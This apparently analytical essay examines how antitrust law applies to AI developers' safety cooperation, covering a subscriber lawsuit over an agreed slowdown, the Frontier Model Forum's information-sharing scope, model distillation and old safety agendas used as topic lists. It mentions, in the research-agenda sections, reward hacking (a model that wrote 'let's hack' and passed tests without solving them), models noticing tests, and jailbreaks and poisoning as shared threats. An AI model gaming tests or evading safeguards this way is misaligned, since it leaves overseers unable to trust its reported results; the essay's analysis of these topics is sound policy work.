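TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement helps the plaintiffs because a company that slows down against its own commercial interest is more likely to be relying on a promise from its rivals. The companies could use the same statement to explain why they have to take this kind of safety measure jointly.

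To win, the subscribers must show that the companies had an agreement. Executives who praise a proposal may share an opinion without promising anything. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact between the companies, but several weeks of joint work on safety tests would not necessarily slow any product. The case is at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. They also do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Most of their case would remain even if the companies proved that their concerns were sincere.

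The AI security bill would make sincerity part of a defence, but it might not have protected these companies even if it had already been law. Before starting any agreed delay, they would have had to send the Justice Department a notice describing a specific covered risk, and a general wish to slow the industry down would probably not have qualified.

### Objections to trusting a stated purpose

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. His suspicion is an objection to purpose-based definitions in particular, because they are only as reliable as a judge's ability to test sincerity. Large companies can use regulation to burden smaller rivals, and an antitrust exemption would then let the large ones coordinate with each other. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology, and would fall behind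 if it slowed down alone, might also ask for both regulation and an exemption. Asking for both therefore does little to show whether a company is sincere.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose structuring safety talks properly instead, until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Structure can guard against pretext better than a purpose test, because an official can check who attended a meeting and what they discussed without judging their motives. But an agreement reached at a structured meeting can still be unlawful.

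Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's fears were genuine, a slowdown then could have protected Anthropic's lead.

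These objections are all much weaker against a topic list or a conduct exclusion. A clause that permits tests for biological risks and forbids discussion of release dates applies regardless of a company's motives.

### Objections to any agreed slowdown

Other critics would object to an agreed slowdown no matter how the clause defined it. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without immunity from antitrust law. She worries that collusion would weaken the other laws that make companies careful. Normally, a company that builds a dangerous product risks lawsuits, and investors who foresee those lawsuits refuse to fund the company. She fears that the leading developers, if allowed to collude, could form a cartel protected from that pressure and also gain political power.

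She would strengthen private lawsuits, whistleblower laws and state enforcement, so that protection does not depend on one federal agency that the industry might capture. An antitrust exemption would instead prevent private plaintiffs from suing over the conduct it covered.

Teachout's argument works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages may not be enough to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost far more than that. Amodei and other supporters of a slowdown have such disasters in mind. Her argument is a good reason not to replace liability with a private agreement, but it does not show that liability alone is enough.

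One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November raised a legal objection to letting safety justify a slowdown that officials concede suppresses competition. Officials would then be weighing competition against another goal, which the expert thought the engineers' case arguably forbids. The expert also thought that officials lack the expertise to do this, and that people could then seek the same treatment for other social and economic aims.

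This objection is stronger against agency guidance than against a statute, because Congress can tell judges to put safety first, while guidance can't change what the Sherman Act means. The agencies could explain which joint work does not restrict competition, or which restrictions help competition, and they could decline to sue over a joint pause. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and if the expert is right, the companies could not defend the pause by arguing that it prevented a catastrophe.

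A capability exclusion would not meet any of the objections to a slowdown, because it does not bar agreed delays.

### What antitrust experts preferred

The Chamber asked its experts whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. According to the Chamber, almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption specifically for AI.

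Their reasons differed. One expert thought that a standards organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law. Another wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters promptly, to reassure companies and set limits for them. A third agreed that such a letter would suit the problem, but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". One favoured regulation before models are released, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives did not keep people safe. The other side offered only brief support, from one expert who said that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope".

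The expert who feared that technology would overtake a statute also expected short-term politics to influence what Congress wrote. A list of risks is more likely to become outdated than a purpose. A judge could still apply the words "to reduce a severe risk from AI" in twenty years, whereas a list of particular techniques, countries or weapons may omit the danger that matters by then. The July bill uses both, so the concern about outdated wording only partly applies to it.

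The Chamber, a business lobby, asked experts about slowing or coordinating releases, so its survey is better evidence about slowdowns than about safety work in general. An expert who rejected an exemption for that might still accept one for warnings about stolen models. The Chamber also chose the experts and published their answers anonymously, without saying how many had replied.

### From a waiver to legislation

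In November Amodei proposed slowing development through legislation rather than an agreement between companies. The law would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of the most advanced AI and set speed limits so that AI systems could not fully take over the work of improving themselves. If a statute required companies to stop at specified danger thresholds, no judge would have to examine their motives for stopping. Felstead had already called such a duty the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term.

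Congress would still have to define what it was restricting. A pause can begin when a model fails a named test and end when the developer has fixed the fault. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it instead. Congress would find it harder to define when a general slowdown should begin or end, or what pace is too fast.

Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's commitment carries little antitrust risk because the company made it unilaterally, and even the subscribers suing Anthropic accept that it is free to slow down on its own. But Anthropic argued in June that a company that pauses alone merely gives up its place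 to a competitor.

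## A short list in use: the Frontier Model Forum and model distillation

While officials and companies argued in 2026 about permission to coordinate, six AI developers were already exchanging safety information under a private agreement. The agreement defines its scope with a list of three topics. About a year after signing, some members were using the arrangement to address rivals who copy a model by collecting its answers, a subject the list does not name.

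### Three permitted subjects

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed the agreement, after the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope. The agreement is voluntary, and only members can exchange information under it.

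| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Threats directed to the "unauthorized access or manipulation" of models | Possible attackers, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy |

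A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data.

The list is easy to apply to most of this work. For example, an engineer who finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus can see at once that the first category covers this finding.

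The third category, "model autonomy", is harder. The ability to carry out long tasks without supervision is dangerous if people lose control of the model, but it is also what developers advertise when they sell AI agents. A company that warns its rivals about the autonomy of an unreleased model also tells them how good its next product will be. The Forum's announcement introduced the agreement as covering "capability advances", which would include almost any progress, but the category covers only autonomy with the potential to cause large-scale harm.

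Limiting the list to a few well-defined risks also lets the Forum bring together the teams who work on them and give them information they can use. It argues that an open-ended mandate leads members to share too much low-value material and too little that matters, because nobody knows who should receive the information.

### Nine permitted uses

The scope clause covers permitted uses as well as subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine ways a recipient may use what it learns: threat detection, safe development of models, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and assessments of a company's own vulnerabilities. Six of the nine descriptions use "solely", "only" or "limited to" to confine the use to safety or security.

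The agreement therefore adds a purpose-based limit to its topic list. If OpenAI sends Google a collection of jailbreaks, Google may train its Gemini models to resist them, but its sales staff may not show them to customers as proof that ChatGPT is unsafe.

Some of the permitted uses are defined loosely. "Safety research" includes work "to promote responsible development", which could describe much of what a developer does anyway. "Safe development" lets a recipient generate training data to close known safety gaps, and a model with fewer gaps is usually easier to sell. A strict capability exclusion might have ruled out this use, but the Forum's members accepted some commercial benefit so that recipients could fix the gaps.

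### What the members have exchanged

By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from a student or an attacker. Earlier, the Forum had connected researchers at different companies to discuss jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

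The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text. It has not disclosed how many exchanges took place, which companies contributed, who settles disagreements about scope, or what its antitrust safeguards are. It gives a good reason for keeping some tools private, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the contract's wording or the number of exchanges. Without more disclosure, outsiders cannot check the Forum's claims that the sharing made models safer and complied with antitrust law.

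### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it (the "teacher") many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model (the "student") on them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner is interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

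The leading developers object to distillation when somebody uses their models to train a competitor, which their terms of service forbid. They do not object to the technique itself. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through more than 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million interactions. That is roughly 670 interactions per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts. If the copier also spreads its requests over several developers' models, no single developer can see all of them, which gives the developers a reason to share information.

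The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes the companies' fear that imitations will undercut them on price and take their customers. US officials estimated the cost to American developers at billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers.

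The security complaint is that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, as Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, warns that a foreign state could use the copied capabilities against the United States, and that criminals anywhere could use a copy that its makers had released openly. Schnabel and Crane explain that many safeguards are separate programs that check requests on the developer's own servers, so a copier never obtains them. A copy may learn to refuse some dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can cheaply train the refusals away.

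It is unclear how much difference distillation makes. Meserole testified that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six, and that he did not think the change was "unrelated" to the growth of distillation (quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI*, 2026). Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason the gap narrowed, because Chinese researchers are inventive and companies can also acquire secrets through hacking or from employees. She adds that distillation can speed up parts of training but cannot reproduce a whole model. Her account fits the public evidence better, but even a modest contribution from distillation would matter if the copied ability were finding flaws in software that runs hospitals.

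### What the members discussed and what they avoided

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

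Meserole's testimony two months later showed how limited the exchange was. He told Representative Vince Fong that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it." He explained that the information needed to counter it was scattered among many companies (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

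Meserole did not say which countermeasures his members had avoided discussing, but identifying distillation and countering it differ legally. A developer that learns a group of accounts looks suspicious can decide for itself whether to close them. If several developers agree to close the accounts, the agreement looks like a boycott. They might also agree to show users less of a model's reasoning, because reasoning makes good training data. Honest customers would then get a worse product from all of them.

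The list would not have authorised such agreements, because it covers exchanges of information, not joint decisions about customers or products. Meserole blamed antitrust law, not the Forum's list, for the members' silence. Adding distillation to the list as a fourth entry would not have removed the risk of a lawsuit. His written testimony asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share, and a footnote adds that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable".

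### Does distillation count as a "threat"?

The nearest entry on the list is "threats", which concerns unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it. Whether large-scale querying through paid accounts counts as unauthorised access depends on what a developer authorises when it sells an account.

The argument for including distillation starts from the terms of service. A developer sells access on the condition that customers identify themselves truthfully and do not use the answers to build a competitor. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to avoid those conditions has no real permission to use the model. The US government's allegations support this reading. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises an April 2026 memo that describes foreign campaigns using jailbreaking and proxy accounts, which hide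 who is really asking. Jailbreaking is manipulation on almost any definition, and the Forum lists it as an example under "vulnerabilities". The examples under "threats" also fit, because a list of suspicious accounts identifies possible attackers.

The argument against starts from the ordinary meaning of "access". The copier opened an account, paid the bill and received answers that the developer had agreed to sell, but it broke a promise about how it would use them. Toner calls this "a contractual violation" and classes it as misuse, alongside scams and cyberattacks. Asking a model ordinary questions, even 16 million of them, does not manipulate it either, because the model works as its developer intended. The Forum also said it meant the agreement to manage key risks to national security and public safety, and a cheaper chatbot poses neither kind of risk.

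Which argument is more convincing depends on the facts. An operation that uses false identities and jailbreaks is a "threat" on any sensible reading, but a company that opens accounts in its own name and quietly breaks the rule against training competing models probably is not.

A third method fits worst. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that copiers can buy other people's conversations with a model, and that this is harder to stop than direct querying. The buyer obtains the same kind of training data without any access to the model, authorised or otherwise, and the person who held the conversation may have been an ordinary customer. A clause that describes the result, such as "attempts to reproduce a model's dangerous capabilities", would still apply when the attacker changes method, unlike one that describes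 the method.

Members could share some information about distillation under the other two categories. If a style of prompt makes a model reveal reasoning that its developer meant to hide, members could report that as a vulnerability. If tests show that a copied model can plan a cyberattack, they could discuss that as a capability of concern. But neither category clearly covers lists of the accounts behind the copying, which is the information developers most need to compare.

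The permitted uses are broader than the permitted subjects. They include improving systems that detect "potential misuse", and distillation fits that description however the copier gained access. But members may do this only for safety and security purposes. A developer would therefore have to ask whether it was closing an account to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands or to protect its revenue, and a topic list was supposed to avoid such questions of motive.

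### Who would decide

The members' lawyers decide first, and their disagreements may never reach a judge. Because sharing is voluntary, a company that reads "threats" narrowly can withhold its account data. A dispute is more likely after an exchange, if one member believes another passed its data to a sales team.

In an antitrust case, the exchange's effect on competition would matter far more than its heading on the list, and this subject makes the companies vulnerable. According to Schnabel and Crane, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts as useful things to share. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. The other three kinds of information reveal something about customers. Large amounts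 of user data could reveal business details and affect prices, and FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) points out that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity did not extend its reassurance to information that might do either.

Toner testified that AI companies already share information about distillation under the 2015 cybersecurity law, but that their legal departments recommend limiting the exchange. Schnabel and Crane consider the law too narrow for this purpose. Whether it covers distillation would depend largely on its exception for breaches of consumer terms of service. Copiers typically connect through the interface that businesses use, so a developer could argue that its contract with them is not a consumer contract. The developer would still have to show an unauthorised effort to harm the security or confidentiality of its system, which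 is difficult if the copier took only answers it had paid for.

Officials have encouraged the companies without settling the antitrust question. Ten days after the news of the exchange, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to discuss it specifically but said such collaboration was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A week later the White House science office, which does not enforce antitrust law, promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

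A House bill on "model extraction attacks" would leave the same gap. It would create a voluntary channel between developers and the Commerce Department, but *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, notes that it does not address the antitrust problems that may keep developers from cooperating with one another. IAPS wants the government to investigate those barriers first and to keep any solution narrow enough to preserve competition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. The AI security bill of July goes further and names distillation among its covered risks.

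### Security or revenue?

Toner asked the Justice Department to confirm that developers may coordinate against distillation "and other security threats", including other misuse of their models. But she warned Congress against measures aimed at distillation alone, which could restrict how American companies offer their products or draw staff away from more important work such as detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She preferred steps that help against many kinds of misuse, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor their models.

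She said her concern was wasted effort, not collusion, but her advice would also make it harder to use safety as a pretext for collusion. Distillation costs developers more sales than any other form of misuse, so a joint programme that pursued it but ignored scams or cyberattacks would look like an attempt to protect revenue. Treating all serious misuse alike would be easier to defend.

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley raised a more basic doubt. He asked what good it would do to beat China if American AI companies succeeded in displacing millions of workers and absorbing everyone's data, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). Other American businesses also have an interest in the outcome. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the House subcommittee that American businesses use Chinese models because they are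 the best-performing models that anyone can download and adapt. If the leading developers jointly stopped others from copying their models' abilities, some of those businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the developers' own products, which an antitrust judge would count as harm.

The developers' best reply is that copies lose the original model's safeguards. A copy that helps someone break into a water company's network is dangerous whether or not it also takes sales from Anthropic. This argument is strong for models with advanced abilities in hacking or biology, particularly if the copier releases the copy openly. It is weak if the copy has learned only to write better marketing emails. It is also weak if the copier adds good safeguards of its own, even though the developer would lose just as many customers.

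The US government's statements do not separate commercial concerns from safety concerns. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, has praised legitimate distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him objecting to the theft of American technology and the harm to American research, not to missing safeguards. In his April memo, quoted by ASIS International, he complained both that copiers could sell comparable products at a fraction of the cost and that they could strip out security protocols. Developers who adopted his definition as their scope clause could act against a copier for commercial reasons alone.

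A narrower entry could limit the members' joint work to preventing the copying of models that had shown a listed capability of concern in tests. An outsider could check the test results, and developers could not use the entry to protect an ordinary chatbot from a cheaper one.

### Widening the list from inside

The published list did not change after the news of April 2026. The February update had slightly reworded the description of threats to "attempts to gain unauthorized access or manipulate" models, but the May brief returned to the original phrase. In mid-2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories and did not mention distillation. The members may have decided that "threats" already covered distillation, amended the agreement privately or exchanged the information under a separate understanding, but outsiders cannot tell which.

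The members can widen the list whenever they agree to, and the Forum has said it intends to refine the arrangement over time. This flexibility is an advantage over a statute, which only Congress can amend. But the people who would approve a new entry work for the companies that would profit from it. Distillation has a serious security case behind it, but the next proposal might cite national security to justify exchanging information about subsidised foreign competitors. The Forum could make such drift easier to spot by publishing each change to the list with its date and reason.

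The Forum also plans to widen its membership, starting with a trial of voluntary sharing with other leading AI developers. This makes sense as a defense against distillation, because SpaceXAI and the smaller companies are outside the Forum, and a copier refused by all six members could still buy answers from one of those companies. But if members ever moved from identifying suspicious customers to agreeing on whom to refuse, a wider membership would leave fewer independent suppliers.

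## Research agendas as topic lists since 2016

The Forum's list of three categories was about a year old when distillation first strained it. Researchers have published longer lists of safety topics since at least 2016. They wrote these lists to guide research, not to limit what rivals may do together, but a lawyer drafting a topic list today would probably start from one. Treating an old agenda as a scope clause is therefore a fair way to test how well such a clause works as the field changes.

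### Five problems from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed five research problems. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so the paper was itself a small piece of joint work between rival developers. They explained each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
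- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to inspect every job thoroughly, so the robot has to learn from cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot uses a harsh cleaner in an office because it worked well on factory floors.

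All five concern accidents, meaning unintended harm from a badly designed system. The paper also supported work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, but treated these as separate topics.

Suppose Google and OpenAI had signed a contract in 2016 that allowed them to work together only on the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a current agenda that can be checked against that contract. It sets out 21 numbered topics and was written after a conference in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

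| Topic in the 2026 agenda | Would the 2016 list admit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | The list names it |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | The list names it |
| Stopping AI agents from doing irreversible damage | Yes | An agent that deletes a company's code has a negative side effect |
| Models that notice they are being tested | By a stretched reading | The 2016 paper mentions agents that "see through" a trap, but only traps for reward hacking |
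| Monitoring models' written reasoning | By a stretched reading | The reasoning can reveal reward hacking, but transparency was a separate topic |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | By a stretched reading | The paper covers inputs that fool a learned reward, but attacks by people belonged to security |
| AI systems that do safety research | By a stretched reading | They could study the five problems, but the list does not cover building a better AI researcher |
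| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly no | Helping a user to build a weapon is abuse, not an accident |
| Filtering weapons knowledge out of training data | No | This also prevents abuse |
| Hardware that proves a developer is keeping an agreement | No | It checks the developer's conduct, not the model's |
| Shared reporting of AI incidents | No | None of the five problems concerns reporting |

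The contract's main problem was its limit to accidents, which would have excluded nearly all work on deliberate misuse. If a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen, it has done what its user wanted, so the harm is not an accident. Today's developers spend much of their safety effort on preventing this kind of harm.

The drafters could have avoided many of these gaps without predicting anything about language models. Security, abuse and transparency were already on the paper's list of related topics, and adding them would have allowed work on jailbreaks, weapons tests and the monitoring of reasoning. Adding all six related topics would have been riskier because one of them is policy, which the paper describes as predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Two rivals could discuss prices under that description.

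### What the old list would have let in

The 2016 contract would also have permitted research that improved products. Under scalable oversight, the paper suggests training a model to predict the reward a person would give, so that a system can learn from a small amount of human feedback. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the list would clearly have allowed. Under distributional shift, the paper proposes experiments on speech recognition with noisy or accented speech, and notes that better results would have obvious practical value.

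A topic can also stay on a list while the reasons for including it weaken. Scalable oversight is still on the agenda ten years later, but Bengio and colleagues now attach a warning about "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work with no net safety benefit. They point out that being able to supervise a very intelligent system also lets a developer build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Rivals who relied on the 2016 list could keep collaborating on scalable oversight with no reason to check whether it still improved safety.

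Safe exploration, which concerns the danger of learning by trial and error in the physical world, has no heading in the 2026 agenda. Keeping an outdated topic on a list does little harm, although it could help justify a project that has no better justification. Reward hacking has lasted because it describes a failure rather than a technique. The 2016 examples include programs that exploited glitches to win video games, while the 2026 agenda describes a model that wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the problems.

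### How much changed in a year

The 2026 agenda revises *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced after a conference in April 2025. Both editions limit themselves to technical research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". As a scope clause, that phrase would be a weak capability exclusion, because "merely" allows work that makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful.

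The first edition had three parts: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems in use. Preparing society for failures and misuse was a subsection of the third part. By 2026 misuse had grown so much that preparing society became a fourth part. The new edition also gives separate headings to AI agents, interactions between agents, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

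The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 entry on "resistance to harmful distillation", which called for ways to detect copying and make it less effective. This change would have mattered a great deal to the Forum's members. The entry was dropped even though distillation became one of the industry's most contested subjects that year. A developer could still argue that distillation falls under the entry on monitoring users, which mentions people who evade detection with multiple accounts. But that entry is about malicious and vulnerable users, and an opposing lawyer would certainly point out that the more specific entry had been removed.

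Either edition would need a conduct exclusion if it were used as a contract. The 2026 agenda includes research on how people use AI systems and how usage spreads. Two developers who pooled detailed usage data under that heading would each learn which customers the other was winning. Bengio and colleagues had no reason to guard against this because they were writing a scientific agenda, not a policy document.

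### Where competitors share an interest

Both Singapore agendas mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest" and compare them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Song and colleagues defined these areas as research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". In 2026 the definition became research and information that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". The second definition is easier to meet, because a project can carry little risk for the participants without benefiting them much.

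The 2026 examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse material from training data, and shared incident reports. The filters are the easiest case because they are simple to share and no developer gains from having such material in its data. Thresholds are harder because a developer can safely publish its own, but a common threshold may lead to an agreed pause.

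Both definitions are a problem for antitrust purposes because they consider only the developers' interests. Collaboration on a topic that meets either definition can still leave customers worse off. The German carmakers, for example, had a mutual interest in the size of their AdBlue tanks.

The agendas also argue that no organisation benefits from AI incidents, because they harm everyone. This is plausible for a catastrophe but doubtful for an ordinary failure, since a company may gain some customers from a rival whose chatbot fails embarrassingly. Developers will therefore probably share reports of ordinary failures less readily than the comparison with aviation suggests.

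*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which the Singapore agendas draw on, sorts topics more systematically. It rates four areas of research against four risks of cooperation between rival countries, chiefly the United States and China. Cooperation could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give somebody the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

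| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Sensitive information | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

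Verification scores well because it can be limited to confirming what a party has already claimed. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations score worse because a good test of a dangerous ability often depends on a method for eliciting it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Song and colleagues warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The matching passage in the 2026 edition omits this warning and says that better tests may be critical within several months.

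Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on judgement, not measurement, and the ratings vary within each area. They think that rivals could evaluate whether a model gives false or biased answers without revealing much, whereas testing its ability to attack computer networks may involve secrets. A drafter using their work would do better to list "tests for bias" than "evaluations".

The paper's ranking is a poor guide to antitrust risk, however. It gives protocols the lowest rating for every risk, yet its examples include deciding when a model is too dangerous and what developers should do about it. If companies agreed on these things, the agreement could amount to a joint pause. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, which the paper rates as more sensitive, would seldom concern a competition enforcer. A topic list for companies therefore needs separate checks for dangerous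 knowledge and harm to competition.

### Would two readers sort the same work alike?

A topic list gives certainty only if the partners would classify a project the same way, and there is little evidence on whether they would. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, kept the 80 they judged relevant to safe AI development, and sorted them into nine approaches. An earlier version omitted some relevant papers because of errors in their code.

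That study shows that careful readers can sort real company research by topic. It is weaker evidence that rivals would agree on the sorting, because another team might apply the same categories differently. Published papers are also easier to classify, because the work is finished and an abstract explains it, whereas partners have to classify a project before they know its results.

Researchers differ on how broadly they define AI safety. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field, includes AI ethics and AI policy, while both Singapore agendas exclude policy research. The same survey describes technical safety as dealing with "safety and utility", and a contract with that wording would cover almost anything that made a model more useful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues took a wider view of safety than the 2016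 paper, adding monitoring and effects on whole systems.

Topics can move between categories even within the same agenda. The Singapore Consensus placed the study of models' written reasoning under "verification" (checking that a system meets its specification) in 2025 and under "control" in 2026. It also moved research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data from verification to training methods. Song and colleagues acknowledged that where a filter for questions about bioweapons belongs in their scheme depends on whether the reader counts it as part of the AI system. These differences don't matter in a research agenda, but they could decide whether a project was allowed under a contract that permitted "verification" but not "control".

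Before signing, partners could test how well they agree by having an engineer and a lawyer from each company classify the same fifty past projects without consulting the other side. The percentage of matching answers could be misleading, because two companies that each approved 90% of the projects at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The individual disagreements would be more useful, because each one identifies an entry that needs rewriting.

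### Keeping a list current

The usual way to keep a topic list current is to review it at fixed intervals. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* describes the 2025 agenda as "a living document", and the second conference came thirteen months after the first. Between reviews, everyone knows what is on the list. But if better tests for dangerous capabilities really are critical within months, an annual review may add them too late.

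A contract that refers to a published agenda also has to specify the edition. The 2025 edition will become outdated, but a reference to the latest edition lets outsiders change the partners' rights by revising the agenda. Under such a reference, two companies working on defences against distillation would have lost their clearest authority for that work in July 2026. The contract could solve this by letting partners finish any project that was permitted when they began it.

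A standing committee can act faster, but choosing its members is difficult. The steering committee for the 2026 agenda included the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, and the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These people know the subject well, but on a contract's committee they would have the same conflict of interest as the Forum's members. Outsiders would have less of a conflict, but the companies would have to show them confidential plans. Any committee can also gradually move a list away from its original scope, because each new topic may look like a small step from the last one it approved.

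Drafters often try to avoid the problem by writing "including but not limited to". Bucknall and colleagues do this when they define the scope of their paper as technical research aimed at making AI safer or at governing it effectively, with examples that "include, but are not limited to" academic research, work in industry and cooperation between states. This wording is sensible in a paper. In a contract, it would mean that the examples no longer set the limit, and the partners would have to rely on the general definition, which depends on what the research is aimed at. The clause would hardly ever become outdated, but it would define permissible work by purpose instead of by topic. A judge might confine the general words to projects that resemble the examples, but the partners could not count on it.

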